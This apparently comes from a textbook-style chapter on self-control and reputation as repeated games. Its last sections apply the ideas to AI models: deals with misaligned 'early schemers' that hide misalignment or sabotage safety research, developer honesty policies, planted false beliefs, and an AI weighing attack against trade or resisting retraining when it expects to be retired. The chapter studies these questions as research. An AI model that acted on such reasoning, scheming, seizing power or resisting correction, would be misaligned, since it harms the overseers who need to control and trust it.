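People can rarely choose for all three occasions at once. Today's self would most like to take the 30 now and have later selves wait. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to today's self.

| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's self waits | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Today's self takes the 30 | 41.3 | 34.2 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, because today's self gains 5 by taking the 30 whatever the other selves do, yet it would rather all the selves waited than all took the 30. Ainslie treats self-control as a repeated version of this game among successive selves.

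A lapse can make later selves less confident that the person will keep her rule, even though they can't punish the self that lapsed. If a recovering alcoholic drinks on Saturday, she has less reason on Sunday to believe that she will stay sober, so resisting for one more evening looks like wasted effort. She can foresee this on Saturday, which gives her a reason not to drink.

In the example, having later selves wait is worth 7.2 to today's self. Giving up 5 today is therefore worthwhile only if a lapse would lower the chance of their waiting by at least about 70 percentage points. With ten occasions instead of three, 32 points would be enough. On this account, resolutions about frequent temptations should be easier to keep than resolutions about rare ones.

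The argument fails when the last occasion is known, as it does in other repeated games. With three occasions, the middle self would take the 30 even if its choice determined the last self's choice, because by waiting it would give up 5 to protect something worth 4.4.

Ainslie calls a resolution that works through precedent a personal rule. Such rules are vulnerable to exceptions. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve has no bearing on the rest of the year, but then she can say the same of her birthday, and of Saturdays. Rules with an obvious boundary should hold better. Ainslie notes that most smokers and about half of alcoholics quit for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Dieters have to eat something, so they have no boundary as clear as the one between smoking and not smoking. The comparison is only suggestive, since losing weight also changes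 hunger and metabolism.

### A reputation with oneself

This account doesn't explain why a lapse on Saturday should change what someone does on Sunday if she knows her own mind, since she learns nothing new from it. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, address this by assuming that people don't know how strong their will is and can't remember how strong a craving felt. People do remember what they did, and they judge themselves by it, much as customers judge a firm by its past conduct.

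Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence for both parts of this. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's later ratings of painful medical procedures differed systematically from their reports at the time. In a study by Quattrone and Tversky, people held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart held out longer, and those who believed it was a sign of an unhealthy one gave up sooner, although holding out could not affect their hearts.

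The model covers two days. The numbers here are invented to fit its assumptions. Each morning, someone who wants to drink less either drinks freely, which is worth 2 at once, or tries to be moderate. If she tries, a craving comes in the evening. Giving in then brings a benefit of 3, while holding out brings a loss of 1 and a benefit of 6.

Temptation distorts both decisions. In the morning, the immediate payoff of 2 feels like 4. In the evening, the cost of 1 feels like 1.25 if she is strong-willed and 3.5 if she is weak-willed. She learns which type she is only during the craving and has forgotten by the next morning. She values payoffs on the second day at 0.9 times those on the first.

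On the second evening, a strong-willed person holds out because 6 − 1.25 is more than 3, and a weak-willed one gives in because 6 − 3.5 is less than 3. Seen from that morning, trying is worth 5 if she is strong-willed and 3 if she is weak-willed, so she tries only if she thinks her chance of being strong-willed is above one half.

On the first evening, a weak-willed person would lose 0.5 by holding out. But if she gives in and remembers it, she won't try the next day, and will get 2 instead of 3. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.9 to her now, which is more than 0.5, so she holds out if doing so means that she will try again.

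1. If her confidence in her willpower starts at one half or more, she always holds out on the first day, even if she is weak-willed.
2. If it starts at one quarter, always holding out would prove nothing, because she would know that she held out regardless of her type. In equilibrium a weak-willed person holds out one time in three. This is just often enough that holding out raises her confidence to one half, as fighting does for the incumbent in the chain-store game. She then tries again the next morning five times in nine.
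3. If it starts below one sixth, she doesn't try on either day.

The weak-willed person with a confidence of one quarter holds out only one time in six if she forgets one lapse in five. If she remembers fewer than about 56% of her lapses, she never holds out, because a lapse is too unlikely to count against her.

Outside control can also do harm. If someone forces her to be moderate on the first day, she learns nothing about her will. Her confidence stays at one quarter, so she doesn't try on the second day. Left to herself, she would have tried that day 28% of the time. Bénabou and Tirole apply this to children with strict parents, although parents may also teach habits that the model leaves out.

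A diary can make lapses harder to forget, but someone who has just lapsed would rather not write it down. Bénabou and Tirole show that a diary can work anyway if inventing a believable entry takes more effort than it is worth. People then write an entry only when they held out, and the next day they treat a blank page as a lapse. The ticked sheet of paper that could help the planner with afternoon tiredness would work the same way.

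### Who builds the reputation and who reads it

In the game between a firm and its customers, a customer loses if she trusts a firm that doesn't deserve it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, Saturday evening's self builds the reputation and Sunday morning's self acts on it. If a weak-willed person's good behavior on Saturday leads her to try on Sunday, she gets 3 on Sunday instead of 2. From Saturday's point of view, the bluff therefore benefits the self that it fools. But on Sunday morning an immediate 2 feels like 4, so that self would rather drink.

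In the tired-afternoon story, tiredness was a player with its own aims and moves, and the planner had to convince it. Here a craving only lowers the payoff from holding out, and the one who must be convinced is the person deciding whether to try. The model therefore avoids the most doubtful assumption in the comparison with a firm, that an impulse responds to expectations. It also doesn't need commitment types, since a strong-willed person holds out because it is worthwhile for her.

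The model requires the tempted self to have a stake in tomorrow. If Saturday evening's self put no weight on Sunday, a weak-willed person would lose 0.5 by holding out and gain nothing, so she would always give in. An impulse that lasts a single round cannot have such a stake, though a drive that lasted several rounds could.

Bénabou and Tirole considered modelling the problem as an endlessly repeated game between selves who know their own willpower, which is closer to Ainslie's picture. They decided against it because such a game has infinitely many equilibria, and because the selves could always agree to overlook a lapse and start again, which is harder when the lapse has damaged their self-image.

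### When a rule becomes a compulsion

A person who fears looking weak to herself may be too strict. To show this, Bénabou and Tirole let the cost of holding out vary. Suppose it is 1 on four evenings in five, as before, and 4 on the fifth, perhaps because of a family wedding. Holding out on a hard evening brings only 3 more in benefits, so it isn't worthwhile in itself.

Suppose also that even the ordinary cost of 1 now feels like 5 to a weak-willed person, so she always gives in. To a strong-willed person, the hard evening's cost of 4 feels like 5, so she loses 2 that night by holding out. But if giving in would stop her from trying the next day, she would lose 0.9 × (4.6 − 2), or 2.34, by giving in, where 4.6 is the average value of trying to someone strong-willed. She therefore holds out.

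With these numbers, she tries in the morning only if her confidence is at least 0.625. If it is lower before the wedding, she will try only if she holds out there, because holding out would prove her strength, while a lapse would leave her confidence unchanged.

At a confidence of 0.7, two rules are self-confirming. Under the strict rule, a person takes every lapse as proof of weakness, so she never dares to lapse if she is strong-willed. Under the lenient rule, she ignores lapses on hard evenings and tries again the next day. The lenient rule is better for both types, because it leaves the strong-willed person better off by 1 on a hard evening and lets the weak-willed person try again afterward.

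The lenient rule depends on her remembering which evenings were hard. If she can't tell a real excuse from an invented one, she can keep the lenient rule only if her confidence is above about 0.89, and otherwise she has to adopt the strict rule. Easy excuses have the opposite effect on a weak-willed person who could have held out on ordinary evenings, because she can blame her lapses on circumstances. Bénabou and Tirole consider this pair of predictions new and testable.

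They suggest that compulsion of this kind could explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. The model alone is weak support for a claim about an illness, but there is some evidence that ordinary people find their own rules too strict. Kivetz and Simonson (2002) offered people a choice between a luxury, such as a massage or a fancy wine, and a cash prize of equal or higher value. About a quarter chose the luxury, explaining that they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible like rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash.

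### Experiments with bundles

Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested bundling with students and real money. For each student, they used an auction to find a pair of sums that produced a preference reversal. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the student a choice between the smaller sum immediately and the larger one six days later, on five occasions ten days apart. If the students had chosen as they did before, all of them would have taken the smaller sum on the first occasion.

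| What the students were told | Share choosing the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| The choice will come up five times, and you can choose differently each time | 33% |
| The same, and your choice now is the best guide to your later ones | 46% |
| Your choice now settles all five | 84% |

The 84% is strong evidence that people become more patient when they choose for a whole series. But a choice that settles all five occasions is a commitment, so it doesn't show willpower. The 33% is closer to the evidence Ainslie needs, because those students remained free to change their minds. They also knew which choice would be the last, so by the standard argument for games with a known end, none of them should have switched. Some of the switching may have been chance, because the auction was designed to find sums near the point where each student was undecided. Telling students to see their choice as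 a precedent raised the share by 13 points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave rats a choice between a smaller amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. The rats chose the larger amount more often when one choice settled the next three trials than when they chose separately for each trial. Adding up a series of rewards evidently doesn't require culture or deliberate reflection. The experiment can't show whether anyone treats a free choice as a precedent, because the rats' choice was binding.

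Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010) repeated the money experiment with students, half of them smokers, who faced four choices two weeks apart. Smokers became more patient both when one choice determined all four and when the experimenters suggested that their current choice would indicate their later ones. Non-smokers didn't change, perhaps because they were already using personal rules.

A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reports that three of four bundling experiments found an effect. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021), a study of 252 people, lists bundling among the methods known to increase preference for larger, later rewards. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* found that bundling made cigarette smokers give more weight to delayed losses in particular. That is encouraging for personal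 rules against smoking, whose main purpose is to avoid a distant loss.

### Why should one choice count as evidence?

Ainslie's main argument that people treat choices as precedents is a thought experiment he devised with Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she has no reason to refuse this one. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, one cigarette is harmless and she again has little reason to refuse. Refusing makes sense only if her future smoking is uncertain and she thinks that this choice bears on it. One cigarette has no physical effect that could determine whether she keeps smoking, so Ainslie concludes that it matters as a precedent.

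One could object that the smoker is confusing a sign with a cause. If her willpower already determines whether she will quit, refusing a cigarette tonight gives her good news about herself but changes nothing. Ainslie answers that the news itself has an effect, because a smoker who expects to fail tomorrow has less reason to resist tonight. He cites a 1977 experiment by Maisto and colleagues in which people who believed they had drunk alcohol felt more craving, whether or not the drink contained any.

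The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that the selves are not in a true prisoners' dilemma, since no self wants to retaliate against a past one. Ainslie replies that a loss of confidence has the same result as retaliation. He illustrates this with a game in which a roomful of people choose, one after another, between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everybody. Nobody retaliates, but a player who gives up the dollar comes out ahead if this leads more than nine later players to do the same.

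In practice, people may not see their choices as precedents. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart and predict how much they would do. Beforehand, participants showed little awareness that their performance in the first session would change their prediction for the second. Ainslie answers that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their predictions as resolutions. He admits that experiments on bundling have not produced dramatic results, and says that people can rarely report using their choices as test cases. The theory therefore relies heavily on thought experiments and everyday experience.

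In one of the 26 commentaries published with Ainslie's 2021 article, the economist Don Ross argues that animals' apparent impatience may be a response to uncertainty, since a bee that leaves a safe flower for a richer patch may meet a wasp. Ainslie replies that animals discount hyperbolically in repeated trials with delays of only seconds, and that people do so even when the rewards are certain. The philosophers Stephen Setman and Daniel Kelly suggest that private resolve grew out of public promises, which put a person's standing with others at stake. Ainslie finds this plausible but notes that Robinson Crusoe could ration his seed grain with nobody watching.

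### Effort and the demand for a single prediction

Ainslie and the dual-self theorists disagree about the cost of resisting temptation. In the dual-self model, the cost depends on how tempting the impulse is, regardless of the person's record of resisting. Ainslie expects the cost to fall as a rule becomes more secure. He cites studies by Dar and colleagues of Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke on board. Neither group felt an urge to smoke at those times, although both had strong urges at others. These findings seem to conflict with a cost that depends on temptation alone. But the flight attendants were subject to a smoking ban, and the Orthodox smokers may have put their cigarettes out of reach, so these cases show the effect of being certain one won't smoke more clearly than the effect of a private rule.

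Fudenberg and Levine object that models of bargaining selves usually have several equilibria, while the dual-self model has one. Ainslie agrees about the multiple equilibria. A small change in how someone classifies a drink, as a lapse or as a New Year's exception, can reverse her choice, so he thinks nobody could predict it from her incentives alone. In his view individuals really are this unpredictable, but whole populations may still be predictable, just as water flows downhill although no one can predict the path of a single molecule.

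A theory that allows many outcomes is harder to prove wrong, but Bénabou and Tirole's model of personal rules doesn't always have this problem. When holding out is always equally hard, the model has only one equilibrium, and several appear only when people can make excuses.

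## Firms and AI systems whose parts are short-lived

The product-choice game treats a firm as one player that never leaves. But real firms consist of people who retire, quit or die, and some leave before the firm's customers do. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps explained how a firm can act as a long-lived player even if everyone in it is short-lived.

### A name that outlives its owners

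An online study guide, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), explains Kreps's argument with a trust game that has the same moves and payoffs as the earlier purchase game. The seller earns 1 by honouring a customer's trust and 2 by abusing it. A seller who works for only one round would abuse any trust, so no customer would offer it.

Now suppose the business has a name, which each seller buys from the previous one and sells to the next. Customers trust the name until a seller using it abuses their trust, and then it is worthless. A seller who pays p for the name and honours trust earns 1 and gets p back, netting 1. A seller who abuses trust nets 2 − p. So honouring trust is more profitable if p is above 1.

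The study guide leaves out discounting. If sellers discount by δ between buying the name and selling it, the most they would pay for it is 1/(1 − δ), the value of earning 1 in every round. At δ = 0.9, that is 10, so selling the name next round is worth 9 today, while abusing trust gains only 1. A one-round seller who can get this price is honest if δ is at least 1/2, the same condition as for a seller who stays forever. The seller doesn't have to care about later customers, but must still be there to collect the price.

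The arrangement is fragile because the name is valuable only if the next seller expects to resell it. If buyers start to doubt that it can be resold, its price falls and honesty is no longer profitable. If everyone knew who the last seller would be, that seller would have no one to resell the name to and so would not pay for it, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier seller. According to the study guide, a reputation in this model also never improves with good service.

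Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, gave a firmer explanation of why names have value by assuming that some owners are better than others and that customers can't see when a name changes hands. If nobody traded names, every name with a good record would still belong to the owner who earned it. Customers would then fully trust such names, so a newcomer would want to buy one. Names are therefore always traded in this model, even when everyone knows when business will end.

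Tadelis also proved that good names can't end up only with good owners. In a last round of business, for example, customers who pay in advance would pay a bad owner as much as a good one with the same name, so both would bid the same for it. But a good name can still be worth something when some bad owners buy one. If 80% of good names still belong to the good owners who earned them and good owners bought half of the rest, then 90% of good names have good owners.

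That model is about ability, so it doesn't show that being able to sell a name makes anyone work harder. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) addresses this by adding opportunistic sellers, each active for two rounds. An opportunistic owner about to retire would have no reason to make an effort if she couldn't sell her firm's name, but a market for names rewards her for good work because it improves the name she is about to sell. If good work raises the price by 3 and the effort costs her 1, she works in her last round too.

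Other theorists disagree about how much this helps. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) found that owners can sell a reputation even when customers see the change of owner, because in equilibrium customers expect the new owner to be good too. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies with a fixed number of generations and found that trade in names did not improve what customers got and could make it worse. In Marvel and Ye's model (*Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, 2008), good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but they may earn less from their reputations while they work, probably because customers can't be sure that whoever uses a good name earned it.

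### Culture as a rule that newcomers can check

Kreps was also interested in how a firm treats its staff. As in Simon's account of employment, the worker has to trust the employer. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains why a reputation for fairness may not be enough. When something unforeseen happens, staff may not know what fair treatment would have been, so they can't tell whether they got it.

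Suppose a flood closes a workshop for a month, and the owner stops paying wages. The staff can't easily tell whether she had no choice or saw a chance to save money. If the firm has always followed the rule that owners go without pay first, the staff only have to check whether she paid herself.

According to Kreps, a firm's culture consists partly of such principles and partly of the means of teaching them. It covers "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done". Managers need to know the principles to apply them, and staff to judge the managers. Shared knowledge of these principles allows managers and staff to be replaced while the reputation stays with the firm. Itoh adds that the theory would work equally well between two firms, such as Toyota and its parts supplier Denso, so it doesn't explain where one firm ends and another begins.

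### Promises to an AI model that will soon be replaced

AI companies also outlast their parts. A company replaces its models as better ones arrive, and each model runs as many separate instances, each of which may handle a single conversation or task. Some researchers worry that a model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and have asked whether the developer could make a deal with such a model.

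*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a misaligned model that is too weak to take control from humans and expects a stronger model to replace it soon. The developer offers to donate money to a foundation that will further the model's interests. In return, the model reveals its misalignment or stops sabotaging safety research. The foundation holds most of the money until people can check whether the model kept its side of the deal.

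The developer is the long-lived player. The model is short-lived because it has only a short time to act, but it may care about what happens long after it has gone. A delayed payment can therefore motivate the model, as long as it believes the payment will come, whereas a delayed payment can't motivate a customer in the product-choice game.

The developer is tempted to break its promises, like the employer in the bonus example, who at δ = 0.9 could credibly promise up to 45 for work that cost the worker 20. That example assumed that every later worker would hear of a broken promise. If later workers heard of one only a tenth of the time, the employer could still credibly promise about 23, which is more than the worker's cost. So a developer could have good reason to keep its promises even if the record of them is incomplete.

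The harder problem is convincing the model that the offer is real. Developers routinely test models with invented situations, and they control almost everything a model sees. Suppose the model loses 20 by helping, and fake offers look the same as real ones but give it nothing. Even if a real offer gives it 45, the model should accept only if at least four offers in nine are real. If only one in a hundred is real, the developer would have to promise 2,000, which would not be credible. Stastny and his co-authors also note that a bigger offer can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly big one creates more.

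*Being honest with AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) proposes three policies to deal with this. Developers would not deceive models about deals, which rules out fake offers of this kind. They would also choose a string of text and always be honest when it is present, except in pretraining data. Finally, they would compensate models that lost out by helping developers, especially models that had been deceived. In the example, if developers paid 45 for help given in response to fake offers, the model would have no reason to worry about which offers were real.

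Researchers' early record of keeping promises to AI models is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt tested whether Anthropic's Claude would accept a deal to reveal that it disagreed with its training. Finnveden considers this a good precedent because the main promises to Claude were kept, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier experiment on models with hidden goals, researchers put a model in a very similar position and did not follow through when it confessed.

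### Can the model check the record?

A customer can ask other customers about a firm, but a model depends on its developer for most of what it knows about the developer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) tries to make a developer's record of honesty harder to fake. The developer would reserve a pair of tags for honest statements and remove those tags from anything users type. It would log every use of the tags, and a compliance officer would report on them each quarter. It would also include internal records of the policy in the model's training data, without removing examples of violations.

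Public discussion of the policy would be recorded on the internet, and future models might be able to tell that it was real. A cryptographic signature would be a stronger check, but Finnveden doesn't know of a way for a language model to verify one without outside tools, which the developer could tamper with.

The strongest argument that a model could check the record comes from *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum. A model that works as an AI researcher inside the company needs accurate knowledge of AI research to be useful, including how hard it is to plant false beliefs in a model. It could also test this by trying to deceive another copy of itself. If faking the evidence for a deal would take more resources than honouring it, the model can reasonably conclude that the deal is real.

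The post concedes that a developer could fake those experiments too, and that current models have no tamper-proof source of information. Developers can already implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents. The post therefore favours payments that the model can verify soon and the developer can't take back, since these need less trust than a promise about the distant future.

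The opposite problem is whether developers can trust the model's promises. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that humans evolved a sense of honour because they dealt with the same people again and again. An AI could do its work without developing anything similar. To avoid relying on honour, the LessWrong post recommends that developers buy things they can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment, before they pay for a promise not to seize power.

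### Trade protected by courts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making the AI a longer-term partner. They consider AI systems roughly as capable as people, whose aims differ from ours. Under current law, an AI is someone's property, and its owner can switch it off or retrain it. Each side then does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs could trade.

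Salib explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025). A contract not to destroy humanity is useless because no court would survive to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one exchanging computing time for medical research. Each trade benefits both sides, and they can trade repeatedly but go to war only once.

This argument depends on how long the AI expects to last. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to it, allowing for the chance of failure, and each round of trade is worth 1. If the AI values every round equally, it prefers trade only if it expects more than ten rounds. A model that expects to be retired after three rounds would attack. Owning property could help, as it does for the retiring shopkeeper, if the model cares what happens to its property after it is gone. A right to refuse retraining would lengthen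 the model's life, but Salib says this might limit how capable AI could become through training.

Filan asked whether reputation could achieve the same thing without new rights. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with each other often, and that in large economies it relies on the law. At present, an owner who emptied an AI's digital wallet would be taking what was already legally theirs. Contracts also work on short-lived players, because they change the payoff from cheating. In Salib's example, keeping someone's goods without paying is worth 5, but a lawsuit cuts that to 2, less than the honest trade is worth.

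### Systems that care only about the present episode

Some AI systems might care only about the current conversation or task, perhaps because they care only about their score on it. They would then be short-lived players in the full sense, and the prospect of a donation in ten years wouldn't motivate them. Finnveden notes that his compensation policy doesn't help with AIs that care only about the next year, and an AI that cares only about the next hour would be even harder to motivate.

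A developer could still reward such a system before the episode ends. The LessWrong post suggests that short-term rewards suit such AIs and that some may need very little to be satisfied, but that others may care about so short a stretch of text that nobody can reward them effectively. Those AIs are probably also less dangerous, since taking power would require them to pursue a plan for longer.

The instance also loses its memory of any negotiation with its developer by default, while the developer keeps what it learned about the instance. Stastny et al. suggest letting the instance write a summary for later instances to read, or training the model on documents about the deal. Either would give later instances a record, but the developer would control what reached them.

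### Many copies of one model

The theory of short-lived players assumes that we can count the players. With AI, it is unclear whether one player is a set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a single conversation, or a larger system of many instances. Forethought's draft policy leaves this question open.

How much the choice matters depends on what the instances want. Suppose an instance plays one round of the simultaneous prisoners' dilemma against a company that will cheat all later instances if this one cheats. The instance gains 1 by cheating, and each later instance loses 1. If it values a later instance's payoff at w times its own, it cooperates when w times the number of later instances is at least 1. With 1,000 later instances, a w of 0.001 is enough, but if w is 0, the instance cheats no matter how many later instances there are.

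The value of w depends on what the copies of a model want, even when their weights are identical. A thousand copies are a thousand short-lived players if each wants a high score on its own task, but they are more like one long-lived player if they all want the same change in the world.

Two instances of a model with the same weights and prompt have the same probability of taking each action, so an instance deciding whether to cheat can expect copies in its position to decide much as it does. This resembles Ainslie's idea that a smoker treats one cigarette as a sign of future ones. Both ideas face the objection that a choice can be a sign of other choices without causing them. Even if that objection is right, people who deal with the model can use what one instance did as evidence about what the next will do.

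But a model's behavior depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and current models can act as if they had different aims in different contexts. Finnveden mentions telling one instance that a copy of it has accepted a deal and asking it to do its part, but he doubts that an instance would be happy for a copy with a very different prompt to represent it. The LessWrong post points out that some deals need very little agreement among copies. A single instance can provide evidence of misalignment, while a promise not to seize power has to bind nearly all of them.

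Salib would choose the legal unit for practical reasons. Households once held property as a unit, and the system worked, though he thinks individual rights are better. He expects a shared set of rights to work best among instances that want similar things, can communicate, and deal with each other often. It would work badly for something like two feuding clans.

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) models two firms that sell under one name, so customers can't tell them apart. In the long run, each firm is tempted to rely on the other's good work. But sharing a name also weakens the temptation to exploit a good reputation, and it can encourage quality if the firms are impatient enough. Instances of an AI model similarly share a name, but the comparison holds only if each instance gains something from the name's reputation.
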